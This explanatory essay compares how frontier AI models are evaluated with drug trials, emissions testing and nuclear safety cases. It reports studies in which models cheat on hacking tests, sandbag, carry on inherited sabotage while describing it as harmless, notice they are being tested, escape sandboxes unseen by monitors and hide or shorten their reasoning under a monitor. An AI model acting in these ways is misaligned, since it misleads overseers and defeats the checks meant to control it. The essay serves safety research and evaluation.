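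The available evidence suggests that written tasks predict even laboratory work poorly. The *Threshold Exceedance* comparison includes a trial in which models made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. The laboratory trial, which used models of the same generation, estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times. The two figures measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study. Still, a regulator who saw only the written result would probably have expected far more novices to succeed in the laboratory than did.

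The volunteers also differ from attackers, in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Most of the novices were undergraduates who were paid by the hour, worked in four-hour sessions and were barred from outside study. A determined attacker could work longer and learn to use the model better. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. But the novices had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that organised groups can pool their skills and that insiders can bypass many controls. It recommends measuring uplift separately for each type of attacker. Drug makers face a milder version of this problem when trial patients are healthier than those who later take the drug.

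Trials of AI models also have no equivalent of a dose. The obvious candidate is how much somebody uses the model, but in the novice trial heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could test this. Models also change far faster than drugs. Four new frontier models came out while the novices were in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended.

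### An FDA for AI

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus urged the US Senate to require a safety review like the FDA's before companies release AI widely.

Carpenter calls the FDA a "veto player" because no drug reaches the market without its approval, and argues that companies would run fewer and less rigorous trials if it lacked that power. The companies conduct and pay for the trials themselves. AI developers face no such requirement. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed an uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it compared, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI had run a trial with GPT-4, but it was 18 months old by then.

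Approval for a stated use is much harder to copy. The FDA has already authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, according to Timo Minssen, a law professor who appears on the same podcast, but each has a stated medical purpose. If a regulator approved a general-purpose model for tutoring, the model would still answer questions about viruses. The regulator could instead judge each model against a list of specific dangers, such as a novice making a known biological weapon, and could also restrict the most capable versions to vetted users, much as some drugs need a prescription. Anthropic already restricts Mythos 5 in this way voluntarily. Neither measure would cover unlisted dangers, and restrictions on users can't apply to published weights.

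The other objection is that trials are slow. Minssen says that approval of high-risk medical devices can take years and cost millions of dollars, and that rigid requirements can discourage gradual improvements. If every model needed a phase 3 trial, most would be obsolete before they were approved. People who want AI development to slow down might accept that, but the requirement would also delay useful models that pose little danger.

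METR proposes large trials about twice a year, covering several models at once, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run before each release are still reliable. This approach assumes a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so it doesn't work for models whose weights have been published or for dangers too great to tolerate for a few months. METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to decide beforehand which results would require them.

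Forecasts can help with that decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the novice trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are only judgements, but a regulator could use them to set a limit on uplift before a trial began. It could then require a trial large enough to show that the model was below the limit, instead of accepting a small one that detected no uplift.

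## Tests of behaviour, and models that notice the test

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help. A model that works as an agent can also do harm that nobody requested, for instance by lying about its work, breaking the rules of a task or undermining the people who supervise it. Behavioural evaluations test for this. Their main weakness is that the model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

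### Staging an opportunity to misbehave

Testers write a scenario that gives the model a job, some tools and an opportunity to do something wrong. They run many versions of it, because small details can change the model's behaviour. A second model then reads each transcript, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the tested model writes while it works. People check the cases the second model flags.

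The wording of a model's instructions can change the result of a behavioural test. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that AISI tested models for attacks outside their assignment. GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often identified the limits of the task in its reasoning and went past them anyway. This behaviour became substantially less frequent when AISI told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. A behavioural score therefore describes a model under the instructions used in the test, while customers will use instructions they write themselves.

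AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, describes a more elaborate test. Four Anthropic models played research agents inside an AI company and had to complete whole tasks without human help. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the tested model's continued operation. A model could have quietly sabotaged the work to protect itself or its successors.

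None of the four committed sabotage. The automated grader flagged a few runs, but people who read them concluded that the grader was wrong. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the true sabotage rate for such tasks. The real bound is looser because the scenarios recombine a limited set of elements and so are not fully independent.

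AISI then made the test harder. It had another model produce realistic records of an agent starting to sabotage a project, cut the records off at various points, and gave them to the tested models as their own earlier work. A well-behaved model would point out the sabotage and correct it. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases while its reasoning showed otherwise. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5% to 8% of such cases. AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview differs so much.

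It is hard to say how much these figures matter, since a model may rarely inherit half-finished sabotage in real work, though it could happen where several models share a project. The method also fails if a model notices that somebody else wrote its supposed history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues investigate this possibility in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. In the full paper on the sabotage tests, Kirk, Souly and colleagues found that the four models seldom noticed that the history was not their own. But Opus 4.7, which had the perfect record, brought up the possibility of a test unprompted notably often. It may be the best behaved of the four, the best at spotting a test, or both.

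### Cheating and sandbagging

Some misbehaviour turns up in tests designed to measure something else. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts a model as cheating when it breaks the rules of a task, or goes outside the task's scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. In AISI's hacking tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the computer they were running on, and probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer, all without being prompted to cheat.

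All five models in AISI's analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of attempted cheating of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI counted attempts with an automated monitor that may miss some, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system.

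When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence, because it often left the cheating out. In some runs, a model considered whether an action was cheating and then took it.

AISI reads the transcripts behind its published results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. Reading transcripts takes time, and the result can still be unreliable afterwards. According to AISI, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suffered significantly from cheating. CAISI searched its own past transcripts and found models that had cheated successfully, some by looking up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online.

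A model that cheats on a test looks more capable than it is. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, has the opposite effect and could get a dangerous model released. Financial Express reports that OpenAI found examples of sandbagging in its tests of Astra.

In December 2025 AISI published a study that used a game between two teams to test ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One team trained models, some of which would deliberately underperform under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably, partly because a sandbagging model can imitate a weaker model well enough that its scores look ordinary. Further training on even one correct solution consistently restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

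That may be good enough for a release decision. Testers mainly need to know what the model can do, and a short round of training before the test helps them find out whether or not the model was holding back. The method requires a correct solution to train on, which testers may not have for the hardest tasks. The sandbagging models in the game were also deliberately made that way, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might respond differently.

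### How testers measure evaluation awareness

A model can adjust its behaviour to a test only if something reveals that it is being tested. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an open-source agent that worked out who was testing it. The agent found the institute's name in network settings and security certificates, and an employee's name in a username. It also made a single request to an internal service that returned more than a thousand names of models AISI had trained, and used them to reconstruct the history of the research. AISI closed the gaps after each round of testing, but the agent found other ways to recover the same information.

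AISI told the agent to find out all it could, so the experiment measured the agent's ability to do so rather than its inclination. Removing every clue may not hide the test, since an unnaturally empty environment is itself a sign of one.

Testers measure evaluation awareness in three ways. The simplest is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. In September 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 did this or something similar about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voice this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. In one of AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested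 in 96% of runs. A model that considers this so often is unlikely to miss an obvious test, though considering the possibility is not the same as concluding that it is being tested.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers sometimes ask it to distinguish records of test sessions from records of real use. All four models in AISI's sabotage study could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. The weakness of this method is that the question itself raises the possibility of a test, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider that possibility while working on a task.

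The third way is to look inside the network. At each step, a model produces a long list of numbers called activations, and researchers have tools that translate patterns in them into words. The blogger akulakov, citing Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of test sessions the model internally represented the situation as an evaluation without writing that it was one.

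For *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic also looked for awareness of being tested that affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the procedure. An investigating model with access to the internal readings reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

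These four figures are on the same scale, so they support the claim that awareness is rising. The others (13%, 29% and 96%) measure different things, so they aren't part of that trend. The 43% also depends on one model's judgement of what another model's activations mean.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Suppose a model sabotages 4% of the tasks it believes are real and none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises three in four tests, testers will see sabotage in 1% of runs, a quarter of the rate in real use. If it recognises every test, they will see none, however many runs they do. But if a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion doesn't distort the results. In the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks for this consistency and permits Claude to say that it suspects a test.

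To find out which case they are in, researchers can suppress the model's awareness of the test. In a technique called steering, they identify the pattern of activations that goes with recognising a test, weaken it while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes.

When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more in some scenarios. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent explanation, that recognising a test reminds the model of its principles, but wrote that it could not rule out that awareness partly explained the low rates of deception in its tests.

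Results for later models vary. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that suppression made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. With Opus 4.7, suppression raised deception more than it had in previous models. The notes also report that across six steering conditions for Mythos Preview, misbehaviour tended to rise with awareness, the opposite of what one would expect if awareness only made models careful. Steering is crude, and weakening one pattern can disturb others, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with tests.

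Hardly anything has been published on how awareness of being tested affects the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, the newest model. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is but offers little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the model's very good test results are hard to interpret. Anthropic put it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which it could solve only by breaking out. It used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This improvement could come from learning to respect limits or from learning to recognise this sort of test.

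Anthropic has at times withheld results for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation for not reporting full results for Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, such as an opportunity for blackmail. The scenarios were variations on three stories, the model often remarked that they looked like tests, and Anthropic did not trust that its behaviour in them showed what it would do in a real crisis.

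### Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

Testers and the automated monitors that watch agents in use both rely on the chain of thought. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts and warned that monitorability was likely to decline unless developers intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties monitorability depends on had weakened, some faster than they had expected.

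AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises that work, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. One finding is that, without writing anything down, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much mathematics without writing anything down could presumably also plan a good deal that way.

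AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

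Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI measures this with more than 13,000 tasks that require a model to solve a problem while following a rule about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. In March 2026, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models, and OpenAI described models' reasoning at the time as generally easy to monitor. In September, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of reasoning chains of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

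A model's ability to control its reasoning doesn't prove that it is being deceitful. The Russian business magazine Инк reports a later OpenAI study in which models with more control were, in some tests, no better at getting past a monitor. Part of the decline comes from developers having a reason to shorten reasoning, since long reasoning is slow and expensive. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but the attempts were visible in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully falsified the reasoning itself. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

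### Blinding in drug trials, and the Volkswagen case

Engineers who test wings and reactors don't have this problem, because their results hold outside the test if they reproduce the physical conditions. A wing bends by the same amount under a given load whether the load comes from a gust or a hydraulic jack, and reactor fuel at a given temperature and pressure behaves the same way in a test as in an accident.

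People do respond to being tested, and medicine has dealt with this for a long time. Patients may feel better because they think they are taking a new drug, and doctors may see an improvement because they expect one. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, published in 1994, two neurologists examined each patient, and only one of them knew which treatment the patient had received. The neurologists who knew saw a benefit from one of the treatments, while those who didn't know saw no benefit from any of them.

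Blinding prevents this by hiding who received the drug. Patients still know that researchers are watching, since they have to agree to take part, but this affects the treated and control groups about equally, so comparing the groups largely removes the effect.

AI testers can use this logic for some purposes. If they run the same model with and without suppressed awareness of the test, the difference is informative even if neither version behaves naturally. Comparing two different models is riskier, because one may recognise the test more often, as Opus 4.7 apparently did. But a release decision usually depends on the absolute rate at which the model would misbehave in real use, which blinding was not designed to measure. Patients in trials often take their pills more reliably than other patients do, so drugs can work less well in ordinary practice. To measure the absolute rate, AI testers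 would have to hide the existence of the test, which drug trials don't attempt.

The Volkswagen scandal is a closer comparison in this respect. In September 2015 American regulators accused the company of equipping diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from signals such as speed, steering-wheel position and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory, where a car's wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers, the software switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

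The Volkswagen case resembles AI testing in that a product can pass every official test and still fail in use, and repeating the official test will never reveal the failure. The two differ in how the behaviour arises. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, so investigators could find the code, prove intent and order a repair. Nobody has to program a language model to behave differently under test. Models learn about AI testing from their training text, and they may learn more from training on exercises that resemble the tests. Investigators have no line of code to find, and the developer may be as uncertain as anyone about how much the model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. The car also relied on a handful of signals, which a tester could have varied one by one, whereas a model can pick up on anything in the text it reads.

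### Three remedies

Researchers from West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval of new cars. AI testers are trying something similar by making artificial tests more realistic and by building tests from real use.

Making tests more realistic has had some success. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test environment that closely imitates the coding agent Claude Code, and models could hardly tell its records from those of AISI's own staff using the real product. But when AISI put its sabotage scenarios into this kind of environment, models could still identify them when asked. The task probably gives the test away. An agent rarely gets a convenient opportunity to undermine safety research,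 and the more tempting testers make it, the less it resembles ordinary work. Synthetic websites like Google's have the same limit. If tests and reality are hard to tell apart, a model may also mistake a real system for a simulated one and take less care with it.

Some tests use tasks drawn from real use instead of invented ones. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given its coding agent. Astra produced about half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol. A sample this large can also help estimate how often fairly rare behaviour occurs. If a certain kind of misconduct never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1 in 18,000 for similar work.

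The results apply only to the kind of work sampled. OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, and they seldom put a model in a position to do something catastrophic, so the sample is least likely to contain the situations that matter most. Parts of the environment also still have to be simulated so that replaying a session doesn't change live files a second time.

Of the available remedies, examining a model's internal states depends least on fooling the model. Anthropic used this approach to find awareness of testing that Mythos Preview had not put into words. Steering, which alters those internal states, is so far the most direct way to estimate how such awareness affects behaviour. OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations as written reasoning becomes less informative. These methods need access to the model's inner workings, which outside testers often lack, and nobody can yet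 check the translations of activations against a known right answer. Steering also disturbs the model, so researchers have to infer from the results how an undisturbed model would behave in real use.

Developers combine all of these with outside testing and observation of the model during training and internal use. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, argues that the resulting assessments are less reliable than developers claim. It points out that Anthropic was only "moderately confident" in the reliability claim supporting its conclusion that Mythos Preview probably has no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous.

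## Arguing that a system is safe: nuclear safety cases and AI safety cases

To justify releasing a model or continuing to train it, someone has to argue from test scores, red-team results and observations of the model's behaviour that doing so is safe enough. Nuclear engineers have long had to rely on such arguments, because they can't stage the accidents that worry them most.

### Accidents that nobody can stage

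An aircraft maker can bend a wing until it breaks, but nobody can melt the core of a full-sized power reactor to see how much radioactive material escapes. Such a test would also cover only one of many possible accidents. Nuclear engineers still do a great deal of testing, which Cantero and Antonacci describe in a case study for Microsoft's comparison of eight fields. Plant staff regularly start the emergency pumps, time how fast the control rods drop and pressurise the containment building to measure leaks. In Idaho, American researchers built a small reactor and deliberately let its coolant escape in a series of experiments that ended in 1985. They used the results to check the computer programs that predict what would happen in a full-sized plant.

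Those predictions start from design basis accidents, a fixed list of accidents that a plant must withstand without releasing more radiation than the rules allow. The classic example is a sudden, complete break in the largest cooling pipe. The designer must assume that a safety component fails at the same time and still show that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below the US limit of about 1,200°C.

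The plant also has several barriers between the fuel and the public, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth. Ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material, sealed metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the whole system.

The barriers matter because the list of accidents may be incomplete. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid much less attention to small leaks that confuse operators. The containment building still held nearly all the radioactive material.

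### A small fault tree

Probabilistic risk assessment covers more than a fixed list of accidents. Engineers take each event that could start an accident, trace how the safety systems might then fail, and calculate how often to expect each combination. Norman Rasmussen led the first full study of this kind for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The study, published in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks.

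Engineers use a fault tree to calculate how likely a safety system is to fail. Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling lines, and either one is enough to cool the core. In each line, the pump fails to start once in 100 demands, the valve sticks once in 200, and the power supply fails once in 200. A line fails if any of these parts fails. For small probabilities, the chance of this is roughly the sum:

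0.01 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.02

The reactor loses its cooling only if both lines fail. If the lines fail independently, the probabilities multiply:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

If the main pipe breaks once in 1,000 years on average, a break with no emergency cooling should happen about once in 2.5 million years.

Now suppose that one in ten of a line's failures has a cause that disables every line at once, such as a flood, or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on each. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.002. The probability that the lines fail separately is 0.018 × 0.018, or about 0.0003, which brings the total to about 0.0023. This is almost six times the first answer, although each line is as reliable as before.

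| Cooling lines | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if one failure in ten has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.0004 | 0.0023 |
| Three | 0.000008 | 0.0020 |

A third line makes the system 50 times safer if failures are independent, but cuts the risk by only about a seventh if they sometimes share a cause. The owner would do better to spend the money moving one line to higher ground.

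In 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A tsunami more than twice as high as the designers had assumed then disabled all but one of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

Past accidents suggest that the calculations tend to be optimistic. The NRC's benchmark for serious core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, which is at least 1 in 4,000. This is a reason to trust a fault tree more for finding the weak points in a design than for the final number. It doesn't refute the calculation for any particular plant, because those reactors had very different designs and regulators.

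### Limits on risk that governments set

A risk calculation is useful for licensing only if somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, drugs and food. In the four older industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that their products meet it. AI companies mostly govern themselves, and both the conditions they respond to and the measures they take are loosely defined.

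British safety regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

If an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, each person's risk of dying in it is about equal to its probability. Under these limits, that probability would have to be below 1 in 10,000 per year to be tolerable at all, and nobody can show that for a frontier model.

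In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York point out a further problem. Engineers measure risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, and the severity of human extinction seems infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem, because it lets whoever is responsible for a risk accept what remains after reasonable precautions. But it helps only a little, because when the possible harm is that large, hardly any precaution costs grossly more than it is worth, and British regulators apply ALARP only below an upper limit that somebody has to choose first.

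### From nuclear licensing to AI

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Under this approach, regulators set goals instead of detailed rules, and the operator must argue in writing that its plant meets those goals. Other industries followed, sometimes after disasters. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and regulations in 1992 required offshore operators to produce safety cases. Car makers, healthcare organisations and managers of high-rise buildings now use them too.

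*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot, on its own, break into a water company's control system. The developer might argue for this in three steps.

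| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every such attack must cross from the office network to the control network | Experts' review of past attacks | A route that nobody has used before |
| The model can't make that crossing, even in a simulation easier than real networks | No successes in 300 attempts | A real network weaker than the simulation |
| The testers drew out as much ability as an attacker could | Scores levelled off long before the computing budget ran out | Better tools, or a model that underperforms on purpose |

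If all three steps hold, the claim follows, unless the result of the 300 attempts was due to chance. By the rule of three, the model's true success rate in the simulation could still be 1%. The layout makes it easy for a critic to challenge one step at a time. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI example that claimed a model posed no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining how the evidence supported that claim.

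The simplest claim to argue for is that a model is unable to do harm, but this stops being true as models improve. No developer could honestly claim that GPT-6 Astra is unable to do harm by hacking, because it beat AISI's hardest cyber range in every run it completed. For a model like that, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold, that barriers outside the model will contain it, or that the model won't try to do harm. These claims are all harder to establish with tests.

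### OpenAI's safety cases for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI adopted the idea two years later, after its models had broken out of a test environment. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

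The documentation has to cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. OpenAI tracks whether models recognise tests, and sets levels of awareness that would block further progress. It also keeps records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

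Another employee then writes a dissent, setting out any flaws they find in the case and a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond to it. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the senior reviewers are a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

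These guidelines describe a procedure and don't claim that any particular run is safe. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes them as far better than existing practice, but doubts that following them all would be a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. thezvi would give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff as well, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a barrier stops it. Nuclear and aviation regulators already collect near-miss reports for much the same reason, since a barrier that held once may fail the next time.

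### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its conclusions about risk along with much of the reasoning. It began with a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first regular edition, covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by a model as "very low but not negligible" and gave the same rating to the risk of people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk of new kinds of weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty.

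The evidence on sabotage included experience with earlier models, a behavioural assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and tests suggesting that the model couldn't undermine that assessment. METR (2026) agreed with the overall rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. The evidence on automated research was thinner. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

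The August edition, also titled Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), sets out the misalignment argument as eight numbered claims. Anthropic had by then raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic considers misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely the company would be to stop that harm.

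Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it has already observed. It is only somewhat confident that it could prevent a catastrophe if there were severe and widespread misalignment it didn't know about, so it relies instead on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

This resembles a fault tree, but most of the branches are labelled with words instead of numbers, so they can't be multiplied together. Three "low" factors in a row give 1 in 1,000 if "low" means 1 in 10, but 1 in a million if it means 1 in 100.

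The branches could also fail for the same reason. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Several later claims depend on it, because they rely on the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. Suppose two of those claims each had a 5% chance of being wrong. If they were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.25%. But if there is a 3% chance that models can hide what they do, and this would defeat both claims, the chance that both are wrong is at least 3%. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and more widespread evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument.

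A simpler failure affected the biological-weapons argument. Anthropic's February case relied partly on filters that block dangerous requests in real time. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic published its rating in February, one of the barriers it relied on was therefore missing for all those people. Anthropic, to its credit, disclosed this, but a safety case that relies on barriers also needs someone to check that they are switched on.

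### Paper safety

A safety case can miss a fatal hazard if nobody checks it properly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, the *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who produced it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for more than 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

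Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the format itself encourages such mistakes. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

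AI developers are at least as exposed to this bias as the Nimrod's engineers were, because they write the safety case and want to release the model. A long record without disaster can mislead them too. OpenAI's written dissent is a sensible response to Leveson's concern, though the dissent's author works for the same company and may have the same blind spots.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases". Some AI researchers have suggested writing risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that this misreads Haddon-Cave's proposal, which Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected. They may be right about the history, but a written argument that the system is unsafe still seems worth having, whatever it is called.

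Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise AI researchers for borrowing the name of the safety case without most of the method. In older industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and update it until the product goes out of service. They list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the others and record who accepted the remaining risk. Much of the AI literature covers only the release decision, and treats a model as safe because the developer tested it and found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and the tests are one check on those decisions. Feakins and colleagues warn that without the earlier work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company was going to do anyway.

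The criticism of the early proposals is fair, but OpenAI's guidelines partly address it by requiring a safety case during training, and Anthropic's August argument includes a claim about its training methods. The York team illustrates its own remedy with a case about dangerous weapons knowledge, which begins with the training data, then adds training to refuse and further training to reason about safety rules. This clearly records what the developer did, but nobody can calculate how much each kind of training helped, so the case still depends on tests of the finished model.

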